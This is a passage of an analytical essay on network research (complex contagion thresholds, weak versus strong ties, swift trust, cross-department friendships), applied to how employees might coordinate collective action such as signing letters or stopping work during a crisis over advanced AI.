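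Centola randomly placed participants in one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another, while in the random networks they were not. He paired one network of each kind and ran six such pairs for three weeks each, with 98 to 144 people in each network. Everyone within a pair had the same number of buddies, so only the pattern of ties differed.

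On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to join than the first alone, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Further invitations had no detectable effect, although few people received that many. People who had received more invitations were also more likely to return to the forum after joining. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever returned, compared with more than 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three.

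Random assignment makes this good evidence that the pattern of ties can affect behaviour. But joining a free forum is far easier than most of what people must do in an emergency. Centola acknowledged this and expected clustering to matter even more for more demanding behaviour. He may be right, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

The experiment also shows that strict thresholds are unrealistic. Each run started with a single participant inviting their buddies. If everyone had needed two invitations, nobody would have joined in either kind of network. But more than a third of people joined even in the random networks, so some of them must have acted on one invitation.

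### What changes if one contact is sometimes enough

The main reply to Centola and Macy builds on that possibility. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), by Dean Eckles, Elchanan Mossel, Amin Rahimian and Subhabrata Sen, keeps the threshold but adds noise. In its basic model, a person always acts if at least two contacts are acting, and acts with a small probability q in each round if only one is.

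One study compared two networks of n people. In the first, people form a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on either side. The second keeps the ties between immediate neighbours but replaces the others with random ties across the ring, so people still have four ties on average. Two neighbours act first. In the original ring, the action then takes at least about n/4 rounds to reach everyone, even if every attempt to persuade someone succeeds.

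In the second network, the action spreads in two stages:

1. At first it creeps along the ring, because only immediate neighbours are likely to be in touch with anyone who is acting, and each new person must act on one contact.
2. Once a stretch of roughly √n neighbours are acting, they have so many random ties between them that two of these probably lead to the same distant person. That person now has two acting contacts and starts a new stretch elsewhere.

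A large enough group of people with long ties can therefore form wide bridges by accident. For a general threshold θ, Eckles and colleagues proved that the time needed in the rewired network is, with high probability in very large populations, less than

4 n^(1 − 1/θ) (log log n)² / q

Spread on the original network takes a time proportional to n, so long ties speed it up if q is large compared with n^(−1/θ), ignoring a slowly growing logarithmic factor. For 10,000 people, n^(−1/θ) is 1% with a threshold of two, 4.6% with a threshold of three and 10% with a threshold of four. For 100 people, it is 10%, 22% and 32%. In smaller communities and at higher thresholds, people must therefore be more willing to act on one contact for long ties to speed up the spread.

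These percentages indicate only the order of magnitude, because the proof applies as n grows without limit. With 10,000 people and a threshold of two, the formula guarantees a faster spread than in the original ring only when q is about 80%. For communities of realistic size, the argument depends more on simulations.

Simulations mostly support the idea that random ties speed the spread of joint action. Eckles and colleagues used real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges, and gave people a 5% chance of acting when only one contact had acted. Replacing 10% of the ties with random ones reduced the average time to reach 90% of people in all five datasets. Adding random ties also worked better than adding ties between people who already had contacts in common. The direction of these effects stayed the same when the 5% chance was cut to 0.1%. However,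 the modified networks kept at least 90% of their original ties, so their local clusters were still largely intact. In an artificial ring of 500 people, where rewiring could destroy the clusters, it slowed the spread when the chance of acting on one contact was very small.

The reply also holds only if people keep acting once they have started. Centola and Macy had included random variation in their simulations and still found that long ties hindered the spread. Eckles and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people in those simulations reconsidered in every round, so someone who started when only one contact was acting soon stopped. With a threshold of two, their proof requires the chance of giving up in any round to be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, that means well below 1%. Sassine and Rahmandad likewise conclude in *How Does Network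 Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* that the outcome depends heavily on whether people switch back and how long they continue to influence others.

This condition is plausible for purchases, which people cannot easily undo, but less so for someone who refuses to work on a dangerous project while every colleague continues, because the pressure to return grows each day.

### Two weeks may be too long

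In the two-team example, suppose everyone still has a threshold of two but also has a 10% chance per day of acting on one contact. The only tie between the teams is A1–B1. B1 takes ten days on average to follow A1. The other four members of the B team then each have a 10% chance per day of following B1, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% per day, and the average wait is 2.9 days. Everyone else follows a day later. The B team therefore takes about 14 days, compared with at most three with the wide bridge.

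The single tie does work eventually, as Eckles and colleagues would predict, contrary to Centola and Macy's strict version of the model. But an average wait of 14 days is too long if the decision is due on Friday. The wait is also unpredictable, with a 35% chance that not even B1 will have acted after ten days. If the daily chance is 1% instead of 10%, the average wait rises to about 126 days.

The long tie has a different advantage, which appears when there are more teams to reach. Suppose the A team can maintain only three outside ties. It can use all three to build a wide bridge to the B team, or it can have one tie to each of three teams, B, C and D. With the 10% daily chance, the average number of complete teams that have acted is:

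| Time since the A team acted | Wide bridge to B | One tie each to B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 1 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 1 | 2.8 |

The separate ties move ahead on about the eighth day, so which arrangement is better depends on how long the crisis lasts. Much of the debate about long ties leaves out duration because it focuses on how a behaviour eventually reaches a whole population.

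Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, examined this choice between reach and reinforcement more generally. They varied the chance that a person acts on an exposure before enough different contacts have acted to reach the threshold, and the higher chance afterwards. They then compared clustered and random networks across the whole range of combinations. Even under the most favourable conditions, the behaviour spread at least five percentage points further on clustered networks in at most 22% of combinations. In most cases it spread at least as far on the random network.

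Clustering helped mainly when people almost never acted on one contact but were very likely to act on several. The second probability had to be nearly twice the first before clustered networks had a clear advantage. Wan and colleagues note that studies of peer influence rarely find ratios above two, and they conclude that clustering's advantage is unlikely to matter for most real behaviour.

That is probably fair for everyday products and habits. But 22% is a share of the possible settings in a model, and it doesn't measure how often each setting occurs in life. An action that could get someone fired may well fall among the few settings where hardly anyone acts first and most people act once their colleagues have.

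Wan and colleagues also found that behaviour spreads more easily when people keep influencing others for longer after acting. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts, a behaviour that influences others for only one round needs more than an 11% chance of passing from one person to a given contact to keep spreading. If it influences them for five rounds, a chance of about 2.3% per round is enough. A visible and lasting act, such as signing a public list, therefore has an advantage over a remark in a meeting.

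### What raises and lowers thresholds

Field experiments confirm that prompts from several people reinforce each other, at least for modest decisions. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) analysed a nationwide marketing campaign that randomly varied whether people had one or two friends whom the company encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Two friends had more effect than two independent attempts at persuasion would have. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) studied a new farming technique in 200 villages in Malawi. The results fit a model in which many farmers have to learn about the technique from more than one person before adopting it.

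Neither study measured individuals' thresholds, which is hard to do outside a laboratory because an observer sees each person at only one level of peer support. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, avoided this problem by asking 399 people what they would do at every level. Participants chose between a guaranteed 100 points and a draw from an urn of 40 balls, where a blue ball earned 300 points and an orange one earned nothing. For each urn, they said whether they would draw if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had done so. The points were worth money, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully.

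When participants could see that 90% of the balls were blue, those willing to draw needed an average of 0.30 peers to draw too, since most would draw whatever others did. The average was 1.83 when only half the balls were blue. Hiding the colours of half the balls in the 90% blue urn raised its average to 1.59 and cut the share of participants who needed at most one peer from 83% to 36%. With every urn, some participants still needed few peers or none.

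Lazzaro and colleagues then used these answers in a simulated network, where long ties never reduced the final number of people who acted. Long ties helped most when thresholds were moderate, and made almost no difference when thresholds were so high that the behaviour hardly spread beyond the first two people. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), by Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion with a purely theoretical model. In that model, new norms spread like news when they were easy to follow and people cared little about conforming, but needed reinforcement when they were hard to follow and people cared a lot about conforming.

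In a crisis, people often don't know how serious the danger is, and the action they are considering is often unattractive. Both conditions raised thresholds in the urn experiment, so adding acquaintances may achieve little. It could be more effective to change the decision itself, for instance by publishing the evidence behind the warning or by finding a first step that puts nobody's job at risk. But participants in the online experiment risked losing only a few points, not a career, so the size of these effects in a real emergency is unknown.

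### Signing, stopping work and sharing a secret

None of the experiments described here asked people to take a serious personal risk, so estimating the thresholds in a crisis over advanced AI is a matter of judgement. The thresholds probably vary a great deal between actions.

Signing a statement seems to have a low or moderate threshold. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War because it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of two rivals, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with names attached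 to only about half. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900.

This growth could be explained by people waiting for others to sign, but also by news of the letter reaching more people. The signatories clearly saw waiting for others as a problem. They wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

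A public letter can partly replace a wide bridge, because B2 can see that hundreds of people have signed, even if B2 knows none of them. Strangers' signatures are probably less persuasive than those of two close colleagues, but there can be far more of them. Letting people withhold their names makes it less risky to go first, though it also makes each signature weaker evidence for everyone else. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed another letter, asking the US government for ways to slow AI development if necessary, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Many people in competing companies are evidently now prepared to sign such letters.

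Stopping work probably has a much higher threshold. One engineer who refuses to continue can easily lose their job without delaying the project by a day. Managers can see who has stopped, and those who stop can later give in and return, a kind of reversal that undermines the case for long ties. Employees may also believe that a rival company will carry on, in which case they need to see people stop at both companies. A single friendship between employees at two companies could carry news of a walkout within minutes, but it would probably not be enough to start a second walkout.

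Sharing a secret fits the threshold model less well. Someone who tells a friend at another company about a dangerous test result usually cannot see whether others have done the same, and the risk of exposure grows with every person who knows. Trust in the friend therefore matters more than the number of people already talking, and one strong tie may be enough. Making the secret public is more like stopping work, since several people who come forward together can confirm one another's accounts and are harder to punish. But they first have to find one another, and each takes a risk by asking.

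## What people will do only for those they trust

Much of what people need from one another in a crisis leaves the person who provides it exposed, as sharing a secret does. A colleague who gives up a week to help, or an expert who takes the time to explain a complicated system, may never get the favour back. If someone admits to doubting the official plan, the manager may hear of it by evening. Acquaintances sometimes take these risks for one another, but there are good reasons to expect this mainly from people with strong ties.

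### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Hansen (1999), in *The search-transfer problem*, studied 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Teams could often use knowledge that another division already had. Hansen expected weak ties to help teams find this knowledge but hinder its transfer to them. He measured the combined effect by how long each project took.

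Teams finished sooner when their division had weak ties to other divisions and the knowledge was simple, but weak ties slowed them down when the knowledge was complex. Hansen calls knowledge simple if it is written down and makes sense on its own, and complex if it exists mainly in people's heads and depends on the rest of a larger system.

A team can sometimes get help sooner through a close friend, even when acquaintances would find the right expert faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs to learn how to shut down a piece of software safely. Acquaintances in ten other teams can locate an expert within a day, while a close friend in another team has to ask around and takes four days. If the expert can simply send a manual, the acquaintances are three days faster. If there is no manual, the expert has to spend eight hours explaining the procedure. The expert gives an acquaintance's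 team one hour a day, but sets aside a full day as a favour to the friend. The team then needs 1 + 8 = 9 days through the acquaintances and 4 + 1 = 5 days through the friend.

In *Knowledge Networks*, Hansen later examined the paths between divisions in the same company. Teams obtained more knowledge and finished faster when only a few steps separated them from divisions with related knowledge. Neither short paths nor the amount of related knowledge in the company explained the difference on its own. Established direct ties made it easier to transfer unwritten knowledge. When the knowledge was in writing, these ties did harm because they took time to maintain and the teams needed them less.

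These studies did not assign ties at random, and product development takes much longer than most emergencies. But they measured speed, which makes them more relevant to a crisis than most research on company networks. They also suggest that a team can take the easy precaution of writing down its shutdown procedure in advance, so that acquaintances can do a job that would otherwise require close friends. Judgement, such as a sense of which odd test results are alarming, is much harder to write down.

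Strong ties may help people share complex knowledge because the two people have practice explaining things to each other, or because they trust each other. Daniel Levin and Rob Cross tested the second explanation in *The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust* (2004), with surveys in three companies. People received more useful knowledge through strong ties, which the researchers attributed to trust in the other person's competence and goodwill. Among equally trusted contacts, weak ties were more useful, presumably because they brought less familiar information. Trusted acquaintances would therefore be excellent sources, but most people probably have few of them.

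### Doubts among friends

Trust also affects whose opinion people accept when they are unsure what to do. David Krackhardt, an American organisational researcher, argued this in *The Strength of Strong Ties* (1992), an essay about a failed union drive at a small information-systems firm he called Silicon Systems. He used the Greek word *philos*, or friend, for a tie between two people who interact, like each other and have a history together. That history lets each predict how the other will handle confidential information.

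Krackhardt had asked the firm's 36 employees whom they went to for advice and whom they considered friends. The people others consulted about work were not always those with the most friends. The employee at the centre of the friendship network was not among the union's keenest supporters and felt pulled in both directions. The union went into the vote without that person's active support and lost.

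Krackhardt explains the result by arguing that a union vote is uncertain and threatening, because employees cannot know how management will react or what will happen to their jobs. They want to hear from someone who cares about their interests, and technical expertise is a poor substitute for that. This agrees with Weimann's observation in the kibbutz that strong ties carried most of the influence on decisions. But this was one vote in one small firm, and Krackhardt explained the result after the fact. Many employees may not have wanted a union, and the most popular employee may have shared their hesitation without causing it. The case is more useful as a warning against assuming that people will follow the expert they consult most.

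People also commonly confide deeply personal matters to someone they have just met, according to sociological and psychological research cited by Small (2021) in *How Actors Mobilize Their Networks in Practice*. Small disputes the common assumption that people in need review their contacts and pick the most suitable one. He imagines a man who comes home with a cancer diagnosis and tells a new roommate his fears because the roommate is there and asks how things are going.

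A new roommate may even be safe to tell, because they know nobody else in the man's life. In a closely knit team, the closure that helps members punish broken promises also gives gossip more routes. If B2 tells B3 in confidence that the shutdown plan will fail, B3 has three other teammates to tell, and all of them know B2. The best person to hear such a doubt may be a close friend in another organisation, who has reason to keep quiet and few shared contacts to tell. But if the doubt involves a company secret, telling an outsider is the disclosure the company is most likely to punish.

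### Help after a hurricane

*Core Networks and Tie Activation* (Hurlbert, Haines and Beggs, 2000) provides more direct evidence about help that is hard to give. It examines which residents turned to their core network, the few people with whom someone discusses important matters, for informal support after Hurricane Andrew struck Louisiana in 1992. The project's grant summary on Grantome describes a survey of local officials and a random sample of residents in the devastated area.

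Residents drew more on their core networks when the people in them knew one another, when the network mixed men and women, or when it contained higher proportions of relatives, men or younger people. Core ties are mostly close already, so the effect of density suggests that connections among members matter in addition to closeness. Friends who know one another may feel more obliged to help because the others will notice if they don't. They may also be easier to organise, since one phone call can reach them all.

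The study measured only how much people used their core ties, so it does not show that close friends helped more than acquaintances did. People with dense networks may also differ in other ways, such as living near their families. Other evidence also suggests that dense networks matter, though. Renzulli and Aldrich (2005), in *Who Can You Turn To?*, found that in ordinary times business owners relied more on their core business contacts for legal, financial and expert advice when those contacts were closely connected to one another. *Emergency communications after earthquake reveal social network backbone of important ties* found a similar pattern in phone records from an earthquake in the Chinese prefecture of Ya'an. At every level of tie strength, people who shared contacts with someone in the affected area called that person sooner than those who did not.

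Personal networks also affected whether people got help from organisations. *The Effects of Personal Network and Local Community Contexts* (1996) used telephone interviews with 594 residents of southwestern Louisiana who were recovering from a disaster. Features of their personal networks had significant effects on five of the seven measures of aid from formal organisations.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Hurlbert, Beggs and Haines wrote an essay for the Social Science Research Council about what their earlier work on Hurricane Andrew implied for New Orleans. People who received more support after Andrew were in better physical health and less depressed, and strong ties, especially to relatives, had been an important source of that support. But the researchers doubted that strong ties would be enough this time. Some economists estimated that as many as 400,000 people in the area had lost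 their jobs. Many residents also needed homes and schools in unfamiliar cities, and research in ordinary times had found weak ties more useful for finding such things. Relatives had scattered, and friends might have lost their own homes.

When members of a close circle live or work in the same place, a single event can leave all of them unable to help. Suppose each of five friends has a 20% chance of being unavailable. If the causes are independent, the chance that all five are unavailable is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If the only cause is an event that affects all five, the chance is one in five.

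Small points out that people often offer help without being asked. In Small's example, a supermarket cashier hears that an old acquaintance has lost her job and offers to find out whether the store is hiring. After Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017, a research team interviewed residents repeatedly over two years. Rice University reports that residents were more willing to ask for and accept help immediately after the storm, because so many people in the community were offering it. Acquaintances may therefore be generous in the first days of a visible disaster. A crisis that outsiders cannot see is unlikely to produce as many offers, so the people affected will have to ask.

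### When cheating pays

Affection can explain why close friends help each other and keep secrets. Self-interest can also explain some of this, because people who expect to deal with each other again have something to lose. Suppose A3 could gain a one-time benefit g by cheating, for example by revealing a colleague's secret in return for a promotion. Afterwards, k people stop cooperating with A3, who loses c from each of them in every later period, such as a month. A3 values next month at δ times this month, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower if A3 is impatient or thinks the relationships may soon end anyway.

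The losses add up to k·c·(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals k·c·δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore does not pay if

g ≤ k·c·δ/(1 − δ)

With c = 1, the largest temptation that A3 would resist is:

| Weight on the future | One person withdraws (k = 1) | Five people withdraw (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 9 | 45 |
| δ = 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Closure raises k, as it did among Coleman's diamond merchants, but δ matters more in this example. When δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the largest temptation A3 would resist falls to a ninth of its earlier size. Five people who may soon be out of A3's life therefore deter A3 less than one long-term partner does.

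A crisis can weaken trust that depends on future dealings, because it can lower δ just as it raises g. An engineer may expect the company to collapse, or may expect to be fired for speaking out. Someone who believes that advanced AI will transform the world within months has reason to discount the future of almost every professional relationship. Rearranging the formula gives g/(g + k·c) as the lowest δ at which people stay honest. With five people ready to withdraw and c = 1, a temptation of 20 requires a δ of at least 0.8. If the crisis raises the temptation to 100, δ must be at least 0.95, even though the crisis has probably lowered it.

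The problem is worse if everyone knows exactly when the relationship will end. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so both sides expect it. Honesty on the day before then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An uncertain ending is less damaging because there is always some chance of meeting again.

Many crises do not end relationships, however. People in a Louisiana town could expect to have mostly the same neighbours after Hurricane Andrew, and those neighbours might remember for years who had refused to help. This raises c, so such a disaster may even strengthen the incentive to be generous. But k includes only people who find out about the betrayal and are willing to act on it. In an emergency, they may be too busy to act, or may still need the cheat's help.

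Some people also behave well when they have nothing further to gain. *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997), by the sociologist Brian Uzzi, draws on fieldwork at 23 clothing firms in New York and describes a manufacturer that was going to move all its production to Asia and stop using its local contractors. It had good reason to keep this secret, because contractors who knew the orders would end might have done the remaining work carelessly. The chief executive still visited the contractors he was close to and told them, and one of them said he had done good work in return. The manufacturer did not tell the contractors with whom it had only an impersonal business relationship.

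According to the formula, one side would have kept secrets and the other would have worked carelessly once the end was in sight. This is only one story, and the people involved had reason to make themselves look good. But it suggests that affection and a sense of obligation can outlast the prospect of future business. In a crisis that might end an industry or a career, an old friend is probably a safer choice than a business partner known for just as long.

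### Popular partners and close-knit ones

People who can choose their partners do not always look for the most trustworthy ones. Berardo and Scholz, in *Self-Organizing Policy Networks* (2010), proposed that the choice depends on how risky cooperation is. In their game, each player either cooperates or defects. A cooperator gains 1 from every other cooperator and loses b to every defector. A defector gains b from every cooperator and nothing from other defectors.

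If a share p of the other players cooperate, cooperating earns an average of p − b(1 − p) from each of them and defecting earns bp, so cooperating is better whenever p is greater than b. To have reason to cooperate, a player must expect more than 30% of the others to do so if b is 0.3, and more than 90% if b is 0.9. If b is above 1, defecting is always better in a single round.

When b is low, people mainly need to know what everyone else is planning, and a well-connected partner can tell them. When b is high, they need partners who will keep a promise, so they should prefer those who also rely on them and those whose other partners they know. Berardo and Scholz called this the risk hypothesis.

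They tested it on organisations that dealt with water policy in ten American estuaries, using surveys from 1999 and 2001. The surveys asked respondents to name the three people they had relied on most in the past year, and the researchers recorded which organisations those people worked for. There were 194 organisations in the first survey. Among the 125 observed in both years, 89 ties survived, 108 disappeared and 146 were new. Berardo and Scholz then estimated which kinds of partner made an organisation more likely to form or keep a tie:

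| Potential partner | Estimated chance of a tie |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% |
| One organisation already relies on it | 12% |
| Eight organisations already rely on it | 37% |
| It already relies on the organisation that is choosing | 18% |

Organisations strongly preferred partners that were popular and partners that reciprocated. They also slightly preferred partners of their existing partners, but this could have been due to chance. The survey asked only for the three most important contacts, which should if anything have favoured close-knit ties, so the evidence that organisations preferred popular partners is quite convincing.

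However, Berardo and Scholz chose these estuaries because they expected most problems there to be low-risk, such as agreeing on common water standards. The results therefore support only the low-risk half of their hypothesis. *Policy Coordination in an Ecology of Water Management Games* provides some support for the other half, since closure stood out more than any other pattern. But that study mapped which organisations took part in which institutions, so closure did not necessarily mean that the organisations trusted or even contacted one another directly.

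In the estuaries, trust seemed to result from ties more than it guided the choice of partners. Organisations did not favour trusting partners, but respondents who had them became more trusting between the two surveys, and those with distrustful partners became less trusting. People can evidently learn to trust within two years, which is encouraging for crisis preparation but of little use once a crisis has begun.

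Berardo and Scholz expected close-knit ties to become more valuable as the easy problems were solved and the risky ones remained. A sudden crisis may not give organisations time to build those ties. If they have spent quiet years seeking out popular partners, they will have good sources of information but few partners they can hold to a promise.

### Strangers with clear roles

Some strangers nevertheless work together under pressure almost at once. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" for this in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996). They were describing groups such as film crews and cockpit crews, whose members may never have met before, must finish a demanding task and will soon separate. The members have no time to build trust through experience, so they begin by trusting one another and watch for signs that they were wrong.

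By their account, this works because people respond to roles more than to personalities. A pilot needs to know what co-pilots do, that a new co-pilot has had the usual training, and that the airline would not have put an incompetent person in the cockpit, but not whether the co-pilot is kind or loyal. Once everyone is busy doing their part, seeing the work go well gives them further reason to trust one another.

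Swift trust is a serious objection to the idea that only long acquaintance can produce trust, but it fits the formula better than it first appears to. Although two members of a film crew may never meet again, which makes δ low for them, many future employers in a small profession may hear about bad behaviour, so k can be large and the future still matters. Swift trust would be harder to explain among strangers with no shared profession and no reputation to protect.

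Meyerson and her colleagues illustrated their theory with examples but did not measure how often such trust fails. The trust they described also has a narrow purpose. A surgeon can rely on an unfamiliar nurse to hand over the right instrument, but is unlikely to ask the same nurse to hide a mistake or lend a month's salary. Clear roles can replace strong ties when the task is known in advance. They help much less when people must share confidential facts or make personal sacrifices, or when a surprise is so unusual that nobody knows whose job it is to respond.

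For many practical purposes, then, appointing a contact may be faster than building a friendship. Suppose the B team always has one member on duty with the authority to shut down its software. A2 can call that person without having met them, and both will know what to do. This arrangement takes an afternoon to set up, whereas A2 might need years to make a friend on the B team.

### Firms with only close partners

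Relying only on strong ties can also do harm. In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), Uzzi analysed which contractors in New York's clothing industry went out of business. Firms with close business partners survived more often than firms that dealt with everyone at arm's length. But the benefit reversed beyond a certain point, and firms that worked only with close partners did worse than those with a mixture of close and impersonal ties.

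Uzzi's interviews suggested several reasons why depending on a few close partners can hurt a firm. The firm is in trouble if one of them leaves unexpectedly. It may also miss new ideas, because its partners know much the same things, and loyalty may lead it to keep supporting a partner who is failing. He also saw advantages in close ties. Partners shared detailed information that they would not have given to others, and they solved problems together as the work went on, where an impersonal customer might have switched suppliers.

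The survival data are observational, and a struggling firm may fall back on its last few loyal partners, which would make close ties look more dangerous than they are. Going out of business over a year also differs from failing to respond in an emergency. But a crisis can also take away a key partner without warning, and the families scattered by Katrina had a similar problem. A close-knit group can protect itself by keeping some businesslike contacts elsewhere, who need little attention and are unlikely to be in the same trouble at the same time.

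## Friendships across organisational lines

Few businesslike contacts will take a risk for a group in trouble, but a close friend in another organisation might. Granovetter expected that such a friendship would rarely be the only link between two groups. In *Informal Networks and Organizational Crises*, Krackhardt and Stern (1988) nevertheless thought such friendships worth creating on purpose. They argued that organisations with many friendships between departments respond better to a crisis than most others.

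### Departments that turn on each other

The argument has four steps:

1. People mostly make friends with those they work beside, so friendships accumulate inside departments.
2. In a crisis, departments compete and blame one another. As Siciliano and Whetsell (2021) explain in *Strategies of Network Intervention*, people are uncertain and fear that whatever another department gets will come out of their own share.
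3. Friends in different departments have a reason to keep cooperating. Friendships inside a department give no such reason, and may make its members quicker to close ranks.
4. Too few friendships cross departmental lines by themselves, so somebody has to arrange them.

Suppose the A team and the B team share six engineers, and a fault threatens both teams' products. The A team asks for all six. If the only tie between the teams is an acquaintance between A1 and B1, B1 will probably hear the A team's official case and suspect exaggeration. But if A2 and B2 are close friends, B2 can ask privately how bad the fault is, and A2 would risk the friendship by lying. The B team may then release some of the engineers to the A team without feeling cheated.

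A2's teammates might see this differently, since an honest answer could mean losing two engineers. Friendships between departments can help the organisation while harming one department, and people who have them may look disloyal when loyalty matters most to their colleagues. Krackhardt and Stern took the organisation's side, writing that without conscious design, informal networks form in ways that are "suboptimal, even dysfunctional, for the organization".

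Some links form without a plan. The book chapter *Organizational Crises* (2010) notes that people who change departments to advance their careers connect their new department with their old one, though the resulting network is haphazard. Granovetter had said much the same about people who change employers.

### Six trials of a simulated crisis

Krackhardt and Stern derived four propositions from their theory and tested one of them in an experimental simulation. Six trials gave statistically significant support for it. The networks had only 25 to 36 people each. *Organizational Crises* makes the same comparison, between an "optimal" structure built according to the theory and a "natural" one that grows out of ordinary socialising.

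As in Centola's health-forum experiment, researchers who set the pattern of ties can largely rule out other explanations, such as sensible managers who encourage both friendship and cooperation. But six trials are not many. If each trial counts as one comparison and the two structures are equally good, the designed one would do better in at least five of the six about 11% of the time. People in a simulation also have no careers at stake and no long-standing grievances against other departments. Real hostility between departments could make friendships between their members more valuable or destroy them.

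A karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary studied in the 1970s gives some reason to fear the second outcome. Its 34 members fell out over a dispute between the instructor and another leading figure, and the club split into two groups of 17 shortly after Zachary mapped their friendships. *On the notion of balance in social network analysis* (2012) quotes his conclusion that the political crisis strengthened friendships within the factions and weakened those between them. Of one set of 19 friendships the paper examines, 18 were between people who ended up on the same side.

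This fits poorly with the third step of the theory, but the club's members could leave and train elsewhere, while departments of the same firm usually have to keep working together. The club is therefore a better guide to a dispute between independent organisations, which can stop working together, than to one within a company.

### Counting the ties that cross

The E–I index expresses the balance between the two kinds of tie as a single number:

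E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of ties between units (external ties) and I is the number within them (internal ties). The index is −1 if every tie stays inside a unit, 0 if the two kinds are equally common, and +1 if every tie crosses a boundary. Krackhardt and Stern expected organisations with a positive index to cope well with crises. The networks they reported had index values ranging from −1 to +1.

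The two teams of five have 20 internal ties and one external tie, which gives an index of (1 − 20)/(1 + 20) = −0.90. With three external ties, the index rises only to (3 − 20)/(3 + 20) = −0.74. To bring it to zero without giving up any friendships, the teams would need 20 of the 25 possible ties between them, and the average person would have eight close friends at work instead of four. If nobody has time for more than four, everyone has to replace two teammates with two people from the other team. Only half the pairs of teammates would then still be close, so each team would lose much of its closure.

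The index also doesn't depend on where the external ties are. It is −0.74 both for three ties that form a wide bridge and for three that each lead to a different person, although in the threshold example the whole B team acted with the first pattern and nobody did with the second.

Organisations of different sizes are also hard to compare. If ties formed at random, two teams of five would have an expected index of +0.11, because there are 25 possible pairs across the teams and 20 within them. Ten teams of five would have an expected index of +0.84, because nearly everyone a person could meet works in another team. A positive index in a large organisation may therefore mean little.

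Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, analysed a month of email among about 197,000 Microsoft employees, whom they divided into 88 teams. Teammates were about 45 times as likely to have exchanged an email as people from different teams (9.1% of pairs compared with 0.2%), yet the company's index was +0.53, which makes it look very open. When the researchers counted emails instead of pairs, 21 of the 88 teams had a negative index. Comparing the two percentages, or comparing the index with what chance would produce, is probably more informative than the index alone.

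Friendships in a Canadian public health department fit the first step of the theory. According to *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions*, 23.3% of them were between divisions, giving an index of −0.53. Friendships were still more likely to cross divisions than the other kinds of tie in the study. A department like this one may already depend on friendships for much of the contact between its divisions.

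### Two responses to COVID-19

Researchers have also measured ties within and between units during a real emergency. *Coordination and modularization* examined the network of departments and agencies that ran China's response to COVID-19, and compared its E–I index with 5,000 random rearrangements of the same network:

| Part of the response | Observed index | Average of random rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
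| Whole network | −0.192 | 0.010 |
| Medical rescue | 0.122 | −0.038 |
| Managing supplies | −0.452 | −0.132 |

Agencies worked across group lines more than chance would predict when they organised medical rescue, but less when they managed supplies. A single index for the whole response would have hidden this difference. It is unclear from these figures whether external ties improved medical rescue.

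*Leadership in a crisis* (Li, 2024) does link networks to results, using several waves of surveys of more than 3,000 employees at 111 chain restaurants during the early outbreak. Restaurants with more cohesive and efficient communication adapted better, and as they recovered, their customer numbers grew faster and their personnel costs fell. Communication was more cohesive where leaders had connected separate groups of staff than where they had created gaps between them.

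This is useful evidence from real businesses whose survival was in doubt. But restaurants that were already well run may have both communicated better and recovered better, and people can communicate well without being friends. Neither study measured friendship, so the case for friendships in particular depends heavily on the simulation.

### Why Boston's West End did not organise

A community can have many close friendships and still be unable to defend itself. The sociologist Herbert Gans described social life in Boston's West End, an Italian working-class neighbourhood, as cohesive. Yet the residents could not even form an organisation to fight the "urban renewal" plan under which the city demolished the neighbourhood.

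Gans attributed this to class culture. In his view, only middle-class people had enough trust in leaders and practice working towards common goals to organise effectively. Granovetter replied in his 1973 paper that other working-class neighbourhoods had organised successfully against similar or lesser threats. He suggested looking at the pattern of ties instead.

In a neighbourhood made up entirely of separate cliques, where people know everyone in their own clique and nobody outside it, leaflets and radio announcements could still tell all the residents about a new protest group. But people rarely act on such messages unless someone they know also passes them on, so enthusiasm would have to develop separately in each clique.

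Trust in leaders would also suffer. Granovetter proposed that people trust a leader when they know someone who can vouch for that leader and, if necessary, intercede with the leader for them. Leaders also have little reason to respond to people they have no connection to at all. A resident of an isolated clique therefore has some reason to distrust the protest's leader.

This kind of fragmentation is hard to notice from inside a group. Gans and his wife got to know the West End through one friendly neighbour, who introduced them to relatives and friends, and the gatherings they attended were mostly that circle's. They would have seen a warm and cohesive group whether or not it was connected to others.

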